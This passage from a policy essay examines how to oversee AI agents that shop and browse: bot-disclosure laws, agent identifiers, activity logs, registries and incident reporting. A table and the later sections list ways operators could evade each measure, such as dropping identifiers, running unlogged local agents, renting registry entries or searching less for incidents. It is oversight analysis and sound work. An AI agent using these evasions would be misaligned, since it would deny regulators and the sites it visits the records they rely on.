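Most shopping agents would fall outside the act, because they exchange data with a shop's server and the act covers communication with people. An agent that bargained with a human salesperson over chat might be covered if it pretended to be the customer. An account that a shopper shares with an assistant might not be, because the shopper takes many of the actions. The act also does not expressly let private parties sue. Skillz did not need a bot law to sue Papaya, because it could rely on federal and New York rules against deceptive advertising.

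The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which publishing executives took to Washington, was introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require AI scraping bots to disclose their identity and purpose to websites and digital platforms of all kinds. Rijo reports that New York passed a bill in June that covers only news sites. The federal bill might also cover a shopper's agent that reads three reviews, depending on how Congress defines scraping.

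Publishers currently rely on robots.txt, a file that states which bots may visit a site, but compliance is voluntary. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies, estimates that 15 percent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed, according to Rijo. TollBit also counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from one for every 200 in the first.

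A disclosure law would change that ratio even if the traffic stayed the same. Suppose a site records 1,000 bot visits and 31,000 human ones, but 2,000 of the "human" visits come from disguised bots. If the law made those bots identify themselves, the site would record 3,000 bot visits and 29,000 human ones, about one bot visit for every ten human visits. Recorded bot traffic would triple in the month the law took effect, and newspapers could misreport this as a rise in AI traffic.

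Honest operators would be the first to comply with a disclosure rule, which would make them the easiest for websites to block. Dishonest ones could route their requests through home connections or operate from another country. An enforcement agency would need a detector to find them, and a false positive would mean wrongly accusing a person or company. Evidence good enough to leave a visit out of an advertising total would probably not be good enough to justify a fine.

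The law would also affect large companies less than small ones. Google, Apple and Microsoft each run crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI in one pass. Rijo reports that about 17 percent of sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training in some way, but fewer than 1 percent block search bots entirely, presumably because they want people to find them. If a new AI company disclosed its purpose, many sites could block its crawler without losing search traffic, but blocking Google's mixed-use crawler could remove them from search results.

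### Proposals for agents

Researchers have proposed measures beyond putting a name on each request. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn who uses agents, where and for what. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions. The card networks already keep registers of agent developers, and a public authority could keep a wider one.

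Each proposal produces a number that is easy to publish and a harder one that says how far to trust it:

| Proposal | Easy number | Number needed to judge it | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Visits that carry one | Share of all agent visits that carry one | Leave it off, or lend it to another operator |
| Activity logs | Actions in the log | Share of real actions that reached the log | Run the agent where nobody keeps a log |
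| Registry | Registered operators | Share of active operators on the register | Rent out a registered company's entry |
| Incident reports | Incidents reported | Incidents per task, and the share of tasks searched | Search less, or define incidents narrowly |

#### Identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance, such as a single chat session. The assistant that bought the running shoes would then have four identifiers. A police department that received a false tip could see whom to contact, which the Philadelphia police could not do. Counting principals would also require linking each instance to a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing this by extending existing login standards, so that a credential shows which user authorised which agent to do what.

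If a customer used the same credential everywhere, shops could combine their records and see that the person who bought running shoes at one shop bought medicines at another. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to prevent this. An issuer would give each person one credential, which proves that its holder is a person without revealing who. The holder would have a different pseudonym at each service, so the services could not match their records.

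This protects privacy but makes it harder to count customers across shops. If 1,000 people each send agents to the same five shops, every shop can correctly count 1,000 customers. A researcher who adds the five counts gets 5,000 and cannot remove the duplicates. To get a national total, someone would have to be able to link the pseudonyms, or a survey would have to ask people how many shops their agents visit.

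Shops could also accept only certain identifiers. If Amazon or Cloudflare admitted only agents from five large companies, a student's home-made agent would have to go undeclared or stay out, and the number of undeclared agents would rise. Chan, Ezell and colleagues recognised that their measures could concentrate power. A law could reduce the danger by requiring agents to be identified and limiting when shops may refuse them, but Amazon would object that it never agreed to serve outside agents.

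#### Logs

Activity logs would help most after something had gone wrong, as with the false police tip. Both sides could match their records more easily if each request carried an identifier that they both kept. An auditor could check whether a provider's log is complete by sending test agents to a website and looking for each visit in the log.

A full log would contain people's instructions, which may mention an illness or a debt. The provider could hold the log and release only the entries a court or auditor asks for, much as Papaya's records came out in a lawsuit. That would protect customers better than a central database, but it would leave the provider in control of evidence against itself. Real-time monitoring is even more intrusive, because a person or program examines the activity as it happens.

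People can also run an agent with a downloadable model on their own computer, where no provider keeps a log. Chan, Ezell and colleagues considered asking the companies that rent out computing power, or the services that agents use, to collect information instead. This would supply some of the missing records, but it would also let more companies see private activity. Many of the people affected would have chosen a local model to avoid that.

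#### Registries

A registry would work roughly like ads.txt, except that shops would look up agents' operators instead of buyers looking up sellers. It would have the same problem with careless resellers, because a registered company could sign requests for customers it had never checked. The registry would have to hold companies responsible for the agents they vouch for, and someone would have to visit a sample of the companies to check that their offices and products exist.

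Fixed costs would fall hardest on small operators. If registration, record-keeping and an annual audit cost $50,000 a year, a company with 10 million users would pay half a cent per user, and a company with 500 users would pay $100 per user. Exempting small operators would help them but would also give large operators a reason to split into many small ones. An exemption for agents that never spend money would be harder to abuse, because a payment leaves a record with a bank or on a blockchain.

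Privacy matters much more if the register lists individuals who run agents for themselves than if it lists only companies, because a public entry with a home address could expose those individuals to harassment.

#### Incident reports

The reporting systems that Chan, Wei and colleagues propose would collect cases of harm that agents cause, but a provider that searches more thoroughly will report more cases. Suppose two providers each run a million tasks. One searches all of them and reports 20 incidents, while the other searches 100,000 and reports 3. The second appears safer, but its 3 cases imply about 30 in total, and with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 88. A regulator that ranked the two by their raw reports would penalize the provider that searched more thoroughly.

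Reports should therefore state how many tasks the provider searched and how it searched them. Small operators could not repeat Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, but they have fewer transcripts, and a random sample would cost less. Affected websites should also be able to report, since they may notice harm that a provider classes as minimal. They would need to tell a regulator what happened without publishing the weakness that let the agent in.

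Large providers could also use an incident system against smaller rivals by reporting every fault they notice in a competitor's agent while classifying their own faults as tests. The regulator would need the underlying log entries to distinguish real faults from tests. It would also need to be lenient with operators that report promptly, because otherwise an operator that found a serious incident in its own logs would gain by not reporting it.
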